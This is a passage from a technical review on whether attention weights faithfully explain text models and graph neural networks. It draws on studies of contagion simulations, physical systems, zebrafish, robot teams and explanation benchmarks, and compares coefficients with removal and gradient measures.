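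With the BiLSTM, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With the word-by-word encoder, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of that difference arises because a word's gradient in the word-by-word model contains its attention weight as a factor. But attention also agreed more with leave-one-out, which recalculates the weights, when the model used the word-by-word encoder, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM lowers agreement because each weight is assigned to one word, while the vector it multiplies may describe the whole text.

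They also expected different weights to produce different predictions. In one negative film review, the model put a lot of weight on the word "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. A computer search then found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Across the datasets, such searches often found weights almost as different from the originals as possible while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The main exception was medical records that the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in them are almost enough to identify diabetes.

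Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but objected to the search for alternative weights because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained attention mechanism would produce them. The IMDb film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the weights of all the words in a review feed into a single number, so it is to be expected that many sets of weights give the same result.

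Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score fell only slightly on a set of news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, but dropped from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. Reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they excluded the two news datasets from further tests.

They then trained a second model for each dataset, rewarding it for matching the first model's predictions with different attention weights. This is a stricter test because a single set of parameters has to work for every text, but the training still succeeded. On IMDb, the second model had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, even though their weights differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. On a dataset of short film-review sentences (SST), the weights could differ by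 almost any amount without lowering accuracy.

In another test, which favoured attention, they imposed the weights from a trained BiLSTM on a simple model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simple model. The table gives that model's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
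|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights performed better than those the simple model learned itself, although the gain on SST was tiny. The weights from the model trained to differ mostly performed poorly, and on two datasets they did worse than equal weights.

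This shows that ordinary training puts weight on words that carry information about the label, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A weight can help a second model even if the first model's output layer discards the word's vector. Learned weights are not arbitrary, but other weights can produce the same predictions, so the two papers' results are more compatible than their titles suggest.

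Later work found that alternative weights are harder to obtain in some settings. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method failed to produce different weights for question answering or sentence inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that alternative weights are also harder to find when the model is trained to predict hidden words as well as to do its main task.

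*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined attention in a large language model that had been told not to use a particular word. When the context strongly favoured the word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 if the model used the word anyway and 0.012 if it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over attention heads, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

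### What carries over to graphs

A graph attention network with one layer resembles the word-by-word encoder, because each message comes from a single node's features. From the second layer on, a node's features also contain information from its neighbours, just as a word's vector in a BiLSTM contains information from the surrounding words. The text results therefore suggest that coefficients should be easier to interpret in one-layer networks. They don't establish this for graphs, because the number of neighbours, the messages and the attention formula all differ from those in the text models.

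The argument about 179 words is weaker for a person with four contacts, although an earlier example showed that different coefficients can give the same aggregate even with three neighbours. Across a whole network, the coefficients can vary much less freely, because the same parameters compute them for every node. Showing convincingly that they could have been different would therefore require training a second network, as in the stricter test by Wiegreffe and Pinter.

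Their test with equal weights applies directly to graph attention networks. For example, the plain sum matched Murphy and colleagues' own design, so modelling their simulated contagions does not require attention coefficients.

Leave-one-out tests measure something slightly different on a graph than in text. Removing a word from a BiLSTM's input also changes the vectors of the other words, whereas deleting an edge in a one-layer graph network leaves the other messages unchanged and affects only their softmax coefficients.

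A bigger difference is that whoever writes a simulation knows who can infect whom, but nobody knows exactly which words should matter in a film review.

### Agreement with a rule and faithfulness to a model

Coefficients can disagree with a known rule and still be faithful to the model, so comparing them with the rule does not test faithfulness. In an earlier example, j infects i, but a network can predict i's infections from k, who lives with j and is nearly always ill at the same time. Suppose the network gives k a coefficient of 0.9 and j a coefficient of 0.1. These coefficients disagree with the rule, but they are faithful if suppressing k's message changes the prediction far more than suppressing j's. In that case, they correctly show that the network relies mainly on k, even though j is the one who infects i.

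Conversely, another network might assign coefficients of 0.9 to j and 0.1 to k, while its readout discards j's message and amplifies k's. These coefficients match the rule but misrepresent how much each node influences the network's output. Both networks could forecast equally well as long as j and k keep falling ill together.

A mismatch between the attention coefficients and the known interaction rule is hard to interpret unless we know whether the network learned the rule. Accurate predictions in new conditions are better evidence that it did than accurate predictions on data like the training data.

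### Coefficients learned on simulated contagion

Murphy and colleagues trained nine networks, each with one, two or four attention modules, on three kinds of simulated contagion. They then measured the coefficients for every combination of sender and receiver states and compared them with the rule of the simulation.

The coefficients matched the rule when the receiver was already infected. Recovery doesn't depend on contacts, and the gates into infected nodes were close to zero. In a simulation with two interacting diseases, the gates into nodes that had both were also close to zero. For healthy receivers, the gates could be above zero whatever the sender's state. The coefficients therefore showed fairly well whether a receiver's contacts mattered, but not which ones. This is plausible because the receiver's term in the formula can close all the gates into an infected node by itself.

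The trained networks' predicted infection and recovery probabilities followed the true ones closely. When Murphy and colleagues used the networks to simulate whole outbreaks on graphs with different average numbers of contacts, the long-run share of infected nodes was almost exactly right for the simplest disease and for the social behaviour. Poor learning therefore can't explain why the gates on healthy contacts didn't match the true rule. As discussed earlier, those gates are defensible if "influence" means the effect of changing a contact's state, but not if it means what the contact currently adds to the risk.

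The simulation with two diseases, A and B, shows a limit that training can't overcome. A person who has only A can still catch B, so a contact with only B matters to them and a contact with only A does not. The reverse is true for a person who has only B. One logistic module without edge features ranks the senders in the same order for every receiver, so it can't give the right gates to both people. Two modules could, with one for each disease. This fits poorly with the remark by Murphy and colleagues that extra modules seem to worsen the problem.

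In the simulation of a social behaviour, even the hoped-for pattern of gates would not show whether a neighbour makes adoption more or less likely. The chance that a person adopts the behaviour rises until about 23 neighbours have adopted it and then falls, so one more adopting neighbour raises the chance if 10 have already adopted but lowers it if 40 have. A gate close to 1 would correctly indicate that the neighbour matters, but it would be the same in both cases because it depends only on the states of the two nodes.

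### Spanish provinces

The Spanish data contain daily new COVID-19 cases for 52 provinces over 450 days, from January 2020 to March 2021. The edges come from a 2018 record of travel by plane, car, coach, train and boat. Murphy and colleagues kept the last 100 days, roughly the third wave, for testing. The model that treats the provinces as independent has almost the same design as their graph network, but lacks the step that combines information from different provinces. It predicted about as well as the graph network.

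They also tried a model that could learn any pattern of dependence between the provinces. It fitted the training period well but did worse on the later data, which supports their view that the epidemic mostly developed within each province during confinement.

This is the same kind of evidence as the equal-weights test for text, and it leaves little reason to interpret the graph network's coefficients as measures of transmission between provinces.

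The trained graph network may still use the neighbours' data. Cases in different provinces often rose and fell together, so a neighbour's recent cases may contain much the same information as the province's own, and the network could use either. Setting the neighbours' messages to zero in the trained network would show how much its predictions depend on them. Murphy and colleagues report neither such a test nor the coefficients for Spain.

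Another problem is that the gates depend on how many people travelled between two provinces in 2018, well before the restrictions. A large gate could mark a route that was busy then but nearly empty when the forecast was made.

### Springs and oscillators

Attention coefficients have come closest to true interaction strengths in a model designed to infer those strengths. In *Learning Heterogeneous Interaction Strengths by Trajectory Prediction with Graph Neural Network*, Ha and Jeong (2022) simulated balls joined by springs and oscillators that synchronize with one another. Some pairs did not interact, and the others had strengths drawn at random from a continuous range. Their model, RAIN, was given 50 time steps and predicted the next 50, without being told the true strengths or which pairs interacted.

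RAIN computes one logistic weight for each ordered pair of objects from the observed movements and keeps it fixed during prediction. The model multiplies all information about other objects by these weights before using it in an object's forecast. Ha and Jeong chose the logistic function over softmax because they wanted absolute strengths, not shares. The full version also uses what they call pairwise attention, which compares the two objects' movements moment by moment so that the model can focus on the times when the objects interacted strongly.

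The table gives the results for ten objects. The correlation is between the learned weights and the true strengths, over all pairs in 2,000 test systems. The errors are mean squared errors after 10 and 50 predicted steps.

| System | Pairwise attention | Correlation | Error, 10 steps | Error, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | No | 0.78 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Springs | Yes | 0.91 | 0.007 | 0.235 |
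| Oscillators | No | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.394 |
| Oscillators | Yes | 0.83 | 0.012 | 0.402 |

The last two rows show that forecast accuracy can be a poor guide to how well coefficients recover interaction strengths. At 50 steps, the two versions predicted the oscillators about equally well, although one had recovered the strengths far better. Their accuracy differed noticeably only at shorter range. A model with no interaction weights, which processed all ten oscillators together, had a slightly lower error at 50 steps (0.383) than either version.

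Long forecasts were hard for all these models. A version of RAIN that received the true strengths had an error of only 0.030, so even with a correlation of 0.83, the remaining inaccuracies in the weights probably matter a great deal over time.

For springs, an earlier method that only sorts pairs into two types, which Ha and Jeong scored as 0 and 1, reached a correlation of 0.86. Much of a high correlation can therefore come from detecting which springs exist, so the increase from 0.86 to 0.91 is a better guide to how much RAIN adds by estimating their strengths. For oscillators, the earlier method failed almost completely, with a correlation of 0.04.

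In a separate test, Ha and Jeong joined two groups of balls with a single weak spring. RAIN detected the spring, but the two-type method missed it and therefore made a poor prediction for the ball at one end.

RAIN probably succeeds because the physics has the same form as the model. The force along a spring is a fixed strength multiplied by a function of the two positions, with the same function for every pair. The pull between two oscillators has the same structure. This is close to the favourable case described earlier, in which the coefficient depends only on a fixed property of the edge and all messages respond to a neighbour's state in the same way. In the infection simulations by Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, all contacts are equally strong and only their states vary.

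The unit of the weights RAIN recovers is arbitrary, so calling them "absolute" is slightly too strong. Halving every weight and doubling every message would change neither the weighted sums nor the correlation. But because the correlation covers 2,000 systems at once, a weight of 0.6 must mean roughly the same thing across systems, which isn't true of softmax shares.

Ha and Jeong also applied RAIN to the joints of a walking person. It predicted the movements better than the alternatives, and they found the weights easy to interpret. For instance, the feet seemed to move fairly independently of the other joints. There are no true strengths to compare them with, so this part of the study shows only that the weights look reasonable.

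### Choosing the relevant vehicle

In *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*, Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023) tested GATv2 on a task with exactly one right neighbour. They were interested in self-driving cars, where engineers often represent a vehicle and the traffic around it as a small graph. Each artificial graph had a central node with two neighbours and a self-loop, and each node had one number as its feature. The network had to pick the more relevant neighbour and output the difference between that neighbour's number and the central node's.

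In an easy version, relevance rose with the difference, so the neighbour with the larger number was always the right one. In a harder version, relevance rose and then fell, so the right choice depended on the central node's number. The table shows how often the right neighbour received the largest coefficient in 20,000 test cases. "Separate" designs have an extra matrix for the central node's features, and "reused" designs process those features with a matrix already in the attention score. Softplus is a smooth function that replaces LeakyReLU.

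| Design | Easy version | Harder version | Mean error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATv2 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.135 |
| Separate | 100% | 49.7% | 0.105 |
| Separate, softplus | 100% | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Reused | 100% | 93.7% | 0.039 |
| Reused, softplus | 100% | 96.4% | 0.020 |

In the harder version, GATv2 did no better than chance at choosing between the two neighbours. In theory, GATv2 can rank neighbours differently for different receivers, and Neumeier and colleagues traced the failure to training. The score contains a matrix for the receiver's features, and this matrix gets no training signal through a hidden unit if that unit's inputs to LeakyReLU have the same sign for all neighbours. This happens easily when there are few neighbours. With softplus, whose slope varies smoothly, the signal rarely vanishes. Across 100 random starting points, softplus made training more reliable.

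The size of the coefficients was also misleading in the easy version. GATv2 always gave the right neighbour the largest coefficient, but that coefficient was often fairly low even though the other neighbour was irrelevant. The modified designs gave the right neighbour a coefficient above 0.9 in over 80% of cases, but occasionally a low one. The coefficients were less decisive for all designs in the harder version.

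Neumeier and colleagues conclude that attention does not generally correlate with relevance, but their results seem to support a narrower claim. With three of the four modified designs, the largest coefficient identified the right neighbour in more than 93% of cases even in the harder version, so the ranking was useful although the exact values were not. The separate design without softplus did no better than GATv2 in the harder version.

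GATv2's low coefficients may also accurately reflect how it computes its output. It multiplies all features by the same matrix and adds them up with positive weights, so it can't directly subtract the central node's number from the neighbour's. A coefficient of 1 on the right neighbour would discard the central node's number, which is needed for the answer, so the network probably has to spread its coefficients to approximate the subtraction. If so, the coefficients differ from the rule because the network can't carry it out, and it would be wrong to read them as relevance even though they accurately describe the network's calculation. Removing each neighbour and measuring the change in the output would test this, but the study compares the coefficients only with the rule.

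### Attention as a baseline for explaining graph networks

Most of the early evidence on attention in graph networks comes from papers that proposed other explanation methods and used attention for comparison. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve a prediction. They tested it on artificial graphs with planted shapes, including the houses in BA-Shapes, where the correct explanation is the shape's edges. GNNExplainer's largest lead over the alternatives in explanation accuracy was 43.0%.

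Ying and colleagues objected that an edge has the same attention values no matter which node's prediction they are used to explain, even though the edge can be essential for one node's label and irrelevant to another's. This is a fair criticism of the raw coefficients and of their average over layers. It doesn't apply to methods such as GAtt, which multiply coefficients along the paths to a particular target node.

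In one follow-up, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), the attention baseline explained a different model than the other methods did. The other methods explained a trained three-layer network that had no attention coefficients, so the experiment took the attention explanation from a second network with attention layers. A low score for the baseline could therefore mean that attention is a poor explanation, or that the second network solved the task in another way. The comparison can measure how well the explanations agree with the planted shapes, but not how faithful they are to a common model.

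It also averaged the coefficients over layers, as did *DEGREE* (2023), in networks with three or four layers. Shin and colleagues' results show that this average discards most of the information about where an edge appears in the calculation. The baseline's poor results are therefore partly due to the averaging.

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, made a broader comparison without proposing a method of their own. In many of their tasks, a network had to predict whether a molecule contains certain groups of atoms, such as a benzene ring, or both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, so the correct explanation is the atoms in those groups. They balanced the data so that each group appeared equally often with and without the other, which stops a network from treating one as a sign of both.

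For each combination of network design, explanation method and task, 195 configurations were trained and the most accurate 10% were kept, all with a predictive performance above 95%. Class activation mapping and integrated gradients gave the best explanations overall. Class activation mapping multiplies each atom's final features by the output weights, while integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank molecule to the real one. Both methods account for what the features contribute to the output, which attention coefficients leave out.

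Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues scored atoms by giving half of each edge's attention coefficient to each of the two atoms it joins. Softmax makes the coefficients on the edges into an atom sum to 1, so every atom gets 0.5 from them, whether or not it matters. Only the coefficients on outgoing edges can distinguish one atom from another, and if attention is nearly uniform, even those mostly reflect the number of bonds around each atom. Softmax normalises coefficients among the neighbours of one atom, but finding the benzene ring requires comparing atoms across the whole molecule.

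In this study too, a network could predict well and still have inaccurate explanations. The explanations tended to become less accurate late in training, even when the network was not overfitting. On some tasks, regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple) also changed the explanations' accuracy independently of predictive performance.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use their own definition of faithfulness, which is whether a method's explanations get worse as the network's predictions do. They test this by damaging the training data. A method that always highlighted the benzene ring, however badly the network performed, would fail. But a method could pass without identifying the atoms that a particular prediction depends on, so the test can't replace removing parts of the input and measuring the effect.

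More recent comparisons have not produced a clear ranking. He and Mishne observe that different studies favour different methods and that many methods struggle with more complex networks and tasks. For attention, at least some of the disagreement comes from how each study turns many coefficients into one score.

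## Designs that make coefficients easier to read

Many of the earlier examples of misleading coefficients depend on something a designer can change, such as messages with many entries or attention that spreads over irrelevant neighbours. Several designs make such changes, but most fix one problem and leave others.

### Messages of a single number

A readout has fewer ways to discard a message that is a single number than one that is a long vector. In *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019) built a network whose messages are single numbers. They filmed groups of 60, 80 and 100 young zebrafish and used the network to predict whether a fish would turn left or right within the next second, based on its own movement and that of its 25 nearest neighbours.

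Two small networks process each neighbour j. The pair-interaction module outputs a number Π_j, which is positive if the neighbour makes a right turn more likely and negative if it makes a left turn more likely. The aggregation module outputs a positive number W_j for the neighbour's importance. The model then computes

z = Σ_j a_ij Π_j, where a_ij = W_j / Σ_k W_k,

and the logistic function turns z into the probability of a right turn. The coefficients sum to 1, as in softmax attention, but no learned readout follows the sum. If a neighbour has a coefficient of 0.3 and a message of 2, it adds 0.6 to z, and no later step can discard that.

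Neighbours can still offset each other, for example when one pulls the fish left and another pulls it right, but the signs of the messages make this easy to see. The coefficient alone still doesn't measure influence. A neighbour with a message of 0 adds nothing to z, whatever its coefficient, although deleting it can change z by raising the other coefficients.

The design also largely prevents training from shifting importance between coefficient and message, as happened in an earlier example. If all 25 neighbours were in the same state, z would equal Π for that state, whatever the weights. Two networks that agree on every possible input must therefore have the same messages, and so the same coefficients wherever the messages differ. Real fish are never all in the same place, so data can establish this only approximately.

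Each module has few inputs, six for Π and four for W, so Heras and colleagues could plot how the outputs depend on speed and position. For turns of 20 to 160 degrees, the model was nearly as accurate as a network that sends 128 numbers per neighbour. It predicted the correct side in 85.1% to 85.3% of cases, compared with 85.6% for the larger network.

They also tested the model on simulated animals with a known rule. If an animal had neighbours in an inner zone, it turned away from them and ignored all others. Otherwise, it aligned with neighbours in a middle zone and moved towards those in an outer zone. The trained model recovered the zones and their extent, including when the simulation changed their size, shape or position. It gave neighbours in the inner zone weights several times higher than the others, which is correct because their presence makes the animal ignore all other neighbours.

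Heras and colleagues also used the coefficients to estimate the average number of interacting neighbours, and the estimates were right in simulations where the maximum number ranged from 3 to 23. They calculated each estimate as the exponential of the entropy of the coefficients, which is 15 for fifteen equal coefficients. For this test, they gave the network each neighbour's rank by distance, which probably made the task easier because the simulation used the same variable to decide who interacts.

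For real fish, the same formula gave an average of 16.6 interacting neighbours, but there is no known answer to check this against. Some of what the model learns about neighbours may not be social. A version trained with the neighbours' movements shifted in time still reached 70.3%, while a model that used only the fish's own movement reached 60%. The neighbours' positions may have helped by revealing where the walls were. If so, the coefficients could describe the model correctly without describing how fish affect each other.

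### Contributions that add up

*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for data with many features, using hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. The model passes each feature of a neighbour through a separate small function, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the neighbour's coefficient. The remaining steps to the class scores are linear, so one can compute exactly how much each neighbour adds to each score.

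Contributions can still cancel, but this is visible in the calculation. When the model converts scores into probabilities, a neighbour with a large coefficient can still have no effect on them if it raises the scores of all classes equally.

Feng and colleagues removed neighbours from the trained model, rescaled the remaining coefficients and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. NTU2012 is a dataset of three-dimensional objects in 67 categories, and Pokec is a social network where the task is to predict users' gender.

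| Neighbours removed | NTU2012: highest weights | NTU2012: random | Pokec: highest weights | Pokec: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0387 | 0.0128 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |

On NTU2012, removing the neighbour with the highest weight had 12.2 times the effect of removing a random one, although it lowered the probability by only half a percentage point. The ratio is large partly because the model gives most neighbours a coefficient of exactly zero. In Feng and colleagues' example, only 7 of 52 candidates had a non-zero coefficient, and removing any of the other 45 can't change the prediction. For that node, removing a random one of the seven would have, on average, about 7 times the effect of removing a random one of all 52. The test is therefore good evidence that a coefficient of zero means no contribution,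 but weaker evidence that the non-zero coefficients rank neighbours correctly.

On Pokec, the ratio was only 1.8. This doesn't count against the coefficients, because removing a neighbour should have little effect if the model hardly uses neighbours. 79% of Pokec's nodes have no neighbours, and a model that ignored the hypergraph was slightly more accurate.

A second version of the model predicts missing chemical reactions in metabolic networks. For this version, Feng and colleagues ranked the other reactions by their whole contribution (structural weight times feature response) instead of by weight alone. In two of the four networks, removing the ten largest contributions caused 66% and 81% of the accuracy loss caused by removing all of them. In the other two, it caused only about 17%, so influence was more spread out.

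### Concentrated coefficients

Training can also discourage near-uniform attention. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, adds a penalty for this to the training of simulated robot teams:

loss = task loss + λ H, where H is the entropy of an agent's coefficients.

In a team of five, these cover the agent itself and four others, so H is at most 1.61. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 10 or 50, depending on the task.

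Kailas and colleagues trained teams of three, four and five agents on each of three tasks. In one, the agents had to reach their goals without being able to sense one another. In another, they had to pass through a gap in a wall. In the third, they had to find a landmark that two of them needed to reach together. Every policy (the network that chooses an agent's actions) had a single GATv2 layer.

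They then treated the coefficients as an explanation that weights each edge in proportion to its coefficient, a_ij, with a complement that weights each edge in proportion to 1 − a_ij. Positive fidelity is the change in the policy's output when only the complement remains, and negative fidelity is the change when only the explanation remains. A good explanation has high positive fidelity and low negative fidelity, so the main score is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity. A second score, unfaithfulness, is 1 − exp(−D), where D measures how far the output distribution moves when only the explanation remains.

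Without the penalty, the coefficients usually scored lower on fidelity than GNNExplainer's masks. With the penalty, they did better than GNNExplainer on both scores across the tasks and team sizes. The penalty's effect on GNNExplainer was mixed.

Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss of task performance, which is roughly right, although the results varied. The success rate rose from 80% to 90% in the navigation task with five agents but fell from 99% to 95% in the landmark task with four agents, where the average search also lengthened from 95 steps to 135.

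The fidelity gains are harder to interpret, because concentrated coefficients may raise the score even when they aren't more accurate. Suppose the test multiplies each message by the explanation's value for that edge. If five agents have equal coefficients, the explanation shrinks the aggregate to 20% of its size, and the complement shrinks it to 80%. The explanation then scores badly even if all five agents matter equally. If one agent has a coefficient of 1, the explanation leaves the aggregate unchanged and the complement reduces it to zero, which is the ideal result.

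Comparing policies trained with and without the penalty is also problematic. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), fidelity scores become unreliable across different models because their outputs may have different scales. The comparison with GNNExplainer avoids this problem because both methods explain the same policy.

Kailas and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that lower entropy increases the distance between the explanation and its complement, which they measure as the sum of |2a_ij − 1| over all edges. But for one agent in a team of five, the sum is 3 whether all five coefficients are equal or two are 0.5 and the rest are zero, even though the entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The distance grows only once a coefficient exceeds 0.5. More importantly, the formula doesn't include the messages, so it would give the same result for a policy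 whose readout ignored them all.

A policy could therefore still give a coefficient close to 1 to an agent whose message the readout cancels. But cancellation between neighbours becomes less likely, since two messages can't offset each other when only one has any weight. GATE makes useless neighbours easier to switch off, but it also leaves the readout unrestricted.

The penalty also causes a problem with softmax attention, because the coefficients still have to sum to 1. If no other agent matters, the weight should go to the self-loop, but training may put it elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues suggest a penalty on logistic gates, which would allow all the gates to be small.

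### Sparse attention in text models

Evidence from text models suggests another limit to concentrating the coefficients. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) replaced softmax with sparsemax, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They compared the weights with gradient measures of importance, both for the original words and for the vectors that attention multiplies. The table gives the average agreement (Kendall's tau) for a BiLSTM encoder, which reads text in both directions.

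| Dataset | Words: softmax | Words: sparsemax | Vectors: softmax | Vectors: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Sparse weights agreed almost perfectly with the importance of the vectors. Part of this agreement is automatic, since a vector with zero weight also has zero gradient. Agreement with the importance of the words stayed low on two datasets and improved on the third. In transformers, it fell on all three, for instance from 0.67 to 0.44 on IMDb.

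Each vector the encoder produces contains information from many words, as Jain and Wallace suspected. Meister and colleagues therefore could not use sparse attention to find a small set of influential words. They suspect that sparsity leads the encoder to spread information across the vectors even more.

The results for robot teams are consistent with this because those policies have one graph layer and each message comes from a single agent's observations, so a zero coefficient does block that agent's information. In a network with several layers, agent j's information can reach agent i through a third agent even if the coefficient on the edge from j to i is zero in every layer. Concentrated coefficients would then show which neighbor passed the information on, but not necessarily where it came from.

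### Stable coefficients

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, address a different complaint, which is that adding a few nodes or edges can change the coefficients and predictions of a trained network drastically. They replace ordinary attention with a version that they call faithful if it meets four conditions for every node:

1. Its highest-ranked neighbours are mostly the same as those of ordinary attention.
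2. This ranking mostly survives small changes to the coefficients.
3. The predictions stay close to those of the network with ordinary attention.
4. The predictions change little when the coefficients change slightly.

None of these conditions concerns a neighbour's effect on the prediction. The first condition uses the ordinary ranking as the standard, so if that ranking is misleading, the new one must be too.

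For example, suppose a network always gives three neighbours coefficients of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the readout discards the first neighbour's message. If we keep the network as it is, it meets the first and third conditions perfectly. The first neighbour keeps the largest coefficient as long as no coefficient changes by more than 0.15, and the predictions change only slightly if the readout is smooth. The network therefore meets all four conditions, even though removing the first neighbour's message has no effect on its predictions.

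The fourth condition is easier to satisfy when a network's coefficients matter less, and a readout that ignored every message would satisfy it completely. Jain and Wallace treated this kind of insensitivity as evidence against attention as an explanation.

Stability is still useful in itself. On a graph of Amazon products, the original graph attention network's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.24 after the graph was disturbed, while the stabilised version's stayed at about 0.86. An explanation that changes completely when someone adds an irrelevant edge would be of little use, even if it correctly described the network each time.

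In one test of influence, Hu and colleagues removed up to half of a graph's edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest coefficients, and counted how many predictions stayed correct. Removing the edges with the highest coefficients reduced accuracy more, for both ordinary and stabilised attention. After an attack that added nodes to the graph, removing the edges with the lowest coefficients improved the ordinary networks' predictions, so those edges had been influential and harmful. Removing them still had little effect in the stabilised version.

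However, the test ranks edges across the whole graph. Softmax coefficients are largest in small neighbourhoods, so removing the highest first tends to cut off nodes that have few neighbours. This could cause some of the damage even if the coefficients around each node were in random order. Ranking the edges separately for each node would avoid the problem.

### Edges that drop out at random

Another approach learns a separate edge mask during training, whereas GNNExplainer fits one to a trained network. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduces a version called GSAT, which classifies whole graphs, such as molecules. For each edge, a small network uses a logistic function to compute a probability p from the features of the two nodes. Each training step keeps the edge in the graph with probability p.

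Training also adds a penalty for each edge:

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

The penalty is zero when p equals r, which is normally 0.7. It is 0.36 when p is 1 and 1.20 when p is 0. An edge that doesn't affect the prediction should therefore end up near 0.7, while edges that the prediction depends on rise towards 1. Only the ranking of the edges is meant as an explanation. The values themselves are easy to misread, since 0.7 looks like a high weight but indicates an edge that doesn't matter.

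GSAT makes hidden cancellation less likely than ordinary attention does, but doesn't rule it out. If the readout discards a message, dropping the edge doesn't affect the prediction, so the penalty pulls p back to 0.7 and the edge correctly ranks low. If two neighbours' messages cancel, dropping one leaves the other uncancelled. The network can prevent this by raising both probabilities to 1, but it then incurs the penalty on both edges without gaining any information.

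The random dropping seems essential. When Miao and colleagues multiplied messages by p instead of dropping edges at random, the explanations became much worse. They infer that ordinary graph attention, which has no such randomness, may not be easy to interpret either. GSAT also gives each edge one probability for the whole network, so nobody has to combine coefficients from several layers.

Miao and colleagues checked the rankings against the parts of each graph that should determine its class. On a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the probability that a relevant edge ranked above an irrelevant one was 99.6%, compared with 91.0% for the best alternative. On artificial graphs with one of two planted shapes, it was 98.7%, compared with 92.5%.

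These scores measure agreement with a known rule, which can differ from explaining the model. In Spurious-Motif, one of the paper's own datasets, a planted shape determines which of three classes a graph belongs to, but in the training data the rest of the graph is also a strong clue. In the most biased version, one GSAT model ranked the shape's edges above others 83.6% of the time but classified only 39.7% of test graphs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. One possible reason for the low accuracy is that GSAT still keeps edges with a probability of 0.7 most of the time, so the network can continue to rely on them.

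*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) raises a more general objection to networks that produce their own explanations. It shows that, in an idealised setting where the network is always right, such explanations can be "trivial", meaning that they only need to reproduce the prediction. Suppose a network predicts whether anyone in a group is infected, and three people are. An edge to any one of them is enough for "yes", so the explanation can leave out the other two. If nobody is infected, a single edge between two healthy people is enough for "no", although the network had to consider everyone to reach that answer.

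A fidelity test that keeps only the highlighted edges would give both explanations a perfect score. Removing those edges and keeping the rest may expose the problem, since the answer would still be "yes" with two infected people left. But *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that such a test runs the network on graphs unlike any in its training data, so a change in the prediction may have little to do with the edges' importance.

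## Measuring influence directly: removal, gradients and explanation methods

Anyone who has the trained network can measure a neighbour's influence instead of inferring it from the coefficient. The simplest way is to remove the neighbour, run the network again and compare the predictions. Other methods use derivatives, or search for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. These methods often give different results for the same neighbour, partly because they measure different things.

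### Two ways to remove a neighbour

Consider one layer of softmax attention, and write a_j for the coefficient of neighbour j, so that the aggregate is z = Σ_k a_k m_k. Suppressing j's message takes one term out of this sum:

change from suppression = −a_j m_j.

Deleting the edge takes out the same term, but the network then recomputes the softmax without j. The other scores stay the same, so the other coefficients keep their proportions. They used to sum to 1 − a_j and now have to sum to 1, which means that each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a_j). The new aggregate is (z − a_j m_j)/(1 − a_j), and subtracting z gives

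change from deletion = a_j (z − m_j)/(1 − a_j).

The effect of suppression depends on how far j's message is from zero, while the effect of deletion depends on how far it is from the average message z. Suppose j has a coefficient of 0.5 and sends 2, and two other neighbours have coefficients of 0.25 each and send 1 and 3. The aggregate is 2. Suppressing j's message halves the aggregate to 1. Deleting the edge raises the other two coefficients to 0.5 each, which leaves the aggregate at 2, so j has no influence by this measure.

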